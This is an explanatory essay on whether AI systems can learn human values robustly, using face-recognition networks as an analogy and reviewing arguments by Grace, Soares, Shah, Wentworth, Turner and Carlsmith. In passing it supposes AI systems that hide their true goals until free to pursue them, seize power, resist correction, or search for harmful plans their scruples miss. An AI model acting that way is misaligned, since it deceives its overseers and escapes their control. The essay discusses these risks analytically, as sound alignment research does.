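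Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that faces are fragile in the same sense as human values, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet networks that learn from photographs of faces do not leave out noses. Almost none of the portraits on a website of computer-generated faces have anything obviously wrong with them, though she once saw a face made of neon green goo. An adult listing values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A trained network makes smaller errors, so the harm depends on how much small errors matter. Grace made a similar argument in 2019, adding that people could keep correcting an AI system's values as long as it did not take over suddenly.

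Grace thinks a system's values might differ from those its developers intended because the training examples are limited, or because the system hides quite different goals until it is free to pursue them. If developers can avoid the hidden goals, she expects the remaining gap to be small and to shrink with more data. The experiments with cows and grass suggest that more data narrows the gap only if it includes cases where the intended value and the shortcut would lead to different behavior. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argued that the gap could be larger than people commonly acknowledge.

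### A face or a particular face

Grace's comparison is about faces in general, while most of the evidence on familiarity is about recognising one person. A program that generates portraits has to learn what human faces look like, but not how to identify anyone. It can make a nose slightly too wide and still produce a good face. The same change to a portrait of a particular woman might make it look like someone else, as Abudarham and Yovel found when they replaced the features people use to recognise identity.

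The room for error depends on whether human values are more like "a human face" or "this woman's face". Grace leans towards the first. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how they reflected, so she thinks acceptable values cover a region. Having an AI system with values inside that region decide the future would be no worse, in expectation, than having some other person decide it. She admits this could still be a huge loss for anyone who thinks a future shaped by their own values would be far better than one shaped by another person's.

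The two versions also call for different kinds of variety, many people for the first and many photographs of one person for the second.

### Typical faces and highest scores

Nate Soares, who has written with Yudkowsky on AI risk, replied that the possible image a network scores as most face-like is not a human face. A classifier gives every image a score, and a program can keep changing the pixels to raise that score. Adversarial examples are made the same way, but with a limit on how much the image can change. Without that limit, the method tends to produce noise and strange patterns that the classifier scores very highly.

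Defenders of the analogy answered that image generators produce typical faces and do not search for the face with the highest score. One defender set a face generator's random input to its most probable value and got an ordinary face.

An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a network scores images from 0 to 100 by how much they look like faces. Real faces score up to 99, but one candidate image in a million is a meaningless pattern that scores 100. A program draws candidates at random and keeps the highest-scoring one.

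| Candidates compared | Chance of ending up with a meaningless pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 64 | 0.006% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

The network is the same in every row. With one candidate, the program is just sampling and will almost certainly return a face, but with ten million it is close to maximising the score and will almost certainly return a meaningless pattern. Wu and colleagues used their reward models to choose the best of 64 answers, which would be quite safe if mistakes were this rare.

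Better training could make meaningless patterns rarer. If only one candidate in a hundred million were meaningless, the risk with a million candidates would fall from 63% to about 1%, but comparing a hundred million would bring it back to 63%. Varied training data can therefore let a developer compare more candidates at the same risk, up to a limit.

Critics of the analogy say that values belong with the maximising case, because the purpose of learning them is to choose good plans. They argue that the equivalent of a face generator would only produce typical futures, without evaluating which are good. Defenders reply that a planner could generate plausible plans and use a learned evaluator to steer towards good ones. Some image generators already combine a model of typical images with guidance from a classifier.

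The critics doubt that this would work for plans. It works for faces because the training images contain so many of them, whereas a very good future might look unlike anything that has happened before. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces, even with a classifier to guide it. That experiment would be worth running because a good result would considerably weaken the objection.

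Grace argued that learning from examples seldom leaves out something essential, which is a narrower claim than the one Soares attacked. The generated portraits support her claim, but they do not show that a learned score would remain reliable under a determined search for its mistakes.

### Richer data

In the 2019 discussion of Grace's argument, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah blamed adversarial examples on image datasets, which he thought were not rich enough for networks to learn the concepts people intend. Networks instead learn other concepts that predict the labels well, he thought. He imagined a system trained on more images in more conditions, along with touch and perhaps sound, that could also act on the world and see what happened. He expected that system to cope with partly hidden objects, or with a picture of a baseball pasted onto an ocean.

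This version of the face argument comes closest to the idea that varied exposure produces robust concepts, but the evidence so far supports only part of it. Training on hundreds of millions of varied images did not protect CLIP from adversarial examples, but that training used only still images and captions. Touch and action might add information that photographs cannot. A faint pattern may predict "dog" in every photograph, but it does not help predict how a dog feels or moves, so a system that also had to predict those things would be under more pressure to learn robust features.

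Shah did not claim that such a dataset would teach a system human values. He said he did not know what data would do so, partly because it is unclear what people value. He preferred to aim for systems that try to help people, just as a personal assistant can help an employer without knowing all of the employer's values.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that "close to human values" has no fixed meaning. Two outcomes might be close together in a network's representation but very different to a person. Developers can check for this with faces because they know which photographs show the same person and can measure whether the network places them close together. Wentworth argued that nobody knows the right measure of distance for values.

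He expected networks with richer visual data to learn roughly the human concept of a tree, but he did not expect them to learn human values in the same way. The concept of a tree is useful for predicting the world, while a system could in principle predict the world without any concept of value. Language models weaken this objection, because people write constantly about what is fair, cruel or honest, and a model needs some concept of these qualities to predict such text well.

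Shah and Wentworth disagreed partly about the standard of proof. Shah wanted to predict what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted a way to verify it. Wentworth compared himself to an engineer who would not build the world's largest bridge just because most earlier bridges had stayed up.

### What "fragile" measures

Alexander Turner, who reviewed the 2019 debate, thought the participants were arguing about an underspecified claim. Fragility is how much the outcome changes when something else changes slightly, so it depends on what changes and what happens next. An error in training a system to learn values is different from an error in the final goal of a system that maximises that goal. The same flawed goal may also do far less damage in a system that pursues it mildly, or in a society that can correct the system.

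How fragile value is depends on the kind of error, as a bound that Turner mentions shows. If a learned score is never more than ε away from an outcome's true value, a system that picks the outcome with the highest score loses at most 2ε compared with the best possible choice. This is because the outcome it picks may be worth up to ε less than its score, and the best outcome may be worth up to ε more than its score. If the error never exceeds 1 point on a 100-point scale, the loss is at most 2 points, and value is hardly fragile.

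The bound only helps if the error is small for every outcome, and the face score in the example above breaks this condition. One image in a million is a meaningless pattern whose score is wrong by 100 points. These patterns add just 0.0001 points to the average error, but they make the largest error 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. A test on ordinary images measures something close to the average error, while the result of a thorough search depends on the largest. Grace and Soares could therefore both be right about the same network.

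Wentworth defended the general question. He suggested asking under which measures of distance human values are fragile, then working out which measure applies to a given kind of AI system. Turner agreed that this framing was useful.

### Knowing and caring

A system may know what people value without acting on it. Many researchers regard this as the real problem, and say they never doubted that a very capable system would understand human values. But in 2008 Yudkowsky described the problem as one of communication, because no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". The success of face networks is some evidence against that worry, but it has little bearing on motivation, because these networks only have to recognise people, not act in their interests.

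In some of the experiments described earlier, a system's behavior did not match what it had learned. The CoinRun agent could reach a coin but usually ran past it, and the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found in a language model did not seem to guide its answers.

Timing also matters, because developers can use a concept to shape a system's goals only if the system learns it early enough. Some pessimists expect a system to understand goodness adequately only after it has become too capable to correct. Carlsmith is more hopeful, because language models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness from human text before developers train them to act as assistants. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape the models' motives. Evolution could not make genetic fitness a human goal in this way, because early humans had no concept of it.

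### Safe enough without being human-like

Carlsmith also questions whether an AI system needs human-like values to be safe. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with strange drives that lead to disaster. He accepts that an AI that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme would leave a world with almost nothing people value. But he thinks developers should instead aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power or resist correction. Its reasons for refusing don't have to match a person's, as long as it refuses in the dangerous situations it actually encounters.

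He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use even on images unlike their training images, despite adversarial examples. A program that sorts cat pictures only has to get enough of them right.

This gives varied training a more achievable goal than teaching a perfect concept of value. Training a system on many kinds of dangerous situation may raise the share it handles safely. However, rare errors matter more when something is searching for them, as a capable agent does. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system with long-term goals might look for the nearest harmful plan that its scruples do not rule out. He also expects strange motives to make behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people, and wants any period of reliance to be short.

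### Facts and disagreements

The identity of the person in a photograph is a matter of fact, whatever viewers think. Moral questions have no comparable record to check answers against, and people disagree about many of them.

The analogy holds fairly well where nearly everyone agrees. Few people would defend blackmail or framing someone for a crime, so labels for such cases can be almost as dependable as names on photographs. In disputed cases, the developer has to decide whose judgement to use, and neither more varied examples nor averaging can settle that. Averaging photographs removes irrelevant differences such as shadows, but with opposing moral views it removes the disagreement itself and may leave a position that nobody holds.

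### How well people can judge

People recognise familiar faces almost without error, and they notice at once when a generated face lacks a nose. They are much worse at recognising good outcomes. A plan can look excellent and turn out terrible, and a network trained on people's approval would learn to approve of it too. Varied examples can reduce the effect of random mistakes in the labels, but they don't correct mistakes that most people share. A system that searches for plans people like could find ones that only look good, much as an attacker finds inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

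A better comparison for this kind of judgement may be matching strangers' faces, a task at which passport officers do not seem to improve with practice. The officers rarely learn whether they were right, and people who judge the long-term effects of a policy often get no clear feedback either. One participant in the 2019 debate went further, arguing that people do not know what they would value in the unfamiliar situations that advanced AI may create.

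The analogy therefore holds best for familiar cases with quick, visible results, such as judging whether a reply is insulting. It is weakest for unfamiliar future situations, where a reliable concept of value would matter most.

### Which examples belong together

People learn more from varied photographs when they know which ones show the same person. This part of the analogy carries over best as a training method. Wu and colleagues made reward models more consistent by linking each answer to its paraphrase. Adding ethical reasons to Claude's training examples may have helped similarly, by indicating what the cases had in common.

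A reliable source for the grouping is harder to find for values than for faces. Everyday encounters, such as conversations, provide much of the grouping for faces. Different accounts of one event are a partial counterpart for values. A developer can know that two people are describing the same quarrel without deciding who was right, and can train a model to ignore differences that come only from how each person tells it.

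That does not show which separate events belong together. Whether a tactful omission counts as a lie is itself a moral question, and a wrong answer could badly mislead a model. Filing Anna's photographs under two names taught the model to rely on her hair. In the same way, labelling all polite deceptions "honest" could teach a model to treat politeness as a sign of honesty.

### From one concept to the next

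Burton and colleagues argued that each face varies largely in its own way, so learning one face does little to help someone learn another. If values were like this, varied examples of honesty would do little to help a model learn fairness, and developers would need a separate set of varied examples for every value.

The experiments on language models give some reason to expect more transfer than that. Probes trained on facts also worked on ethical statements, though not on sycophantic lies. Training models on ethical advice or insecure code also changed how they behaved in other contexts.

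More hopefully, the network that Blauch and colleagues had trained on many faces could learn a new person from as few as ten photographs. A model that had learned many values might likewise need only a few examples to learn another. However, it would have far fewer concepts to learn from. One of the studies described earlier covered 66 values, while a standard face collection contains more than 8,000 people. Researchers could test the idea by training models on different numbers of values, with the same total number of examples, and measuring how many examples each model needs to learn a new value.
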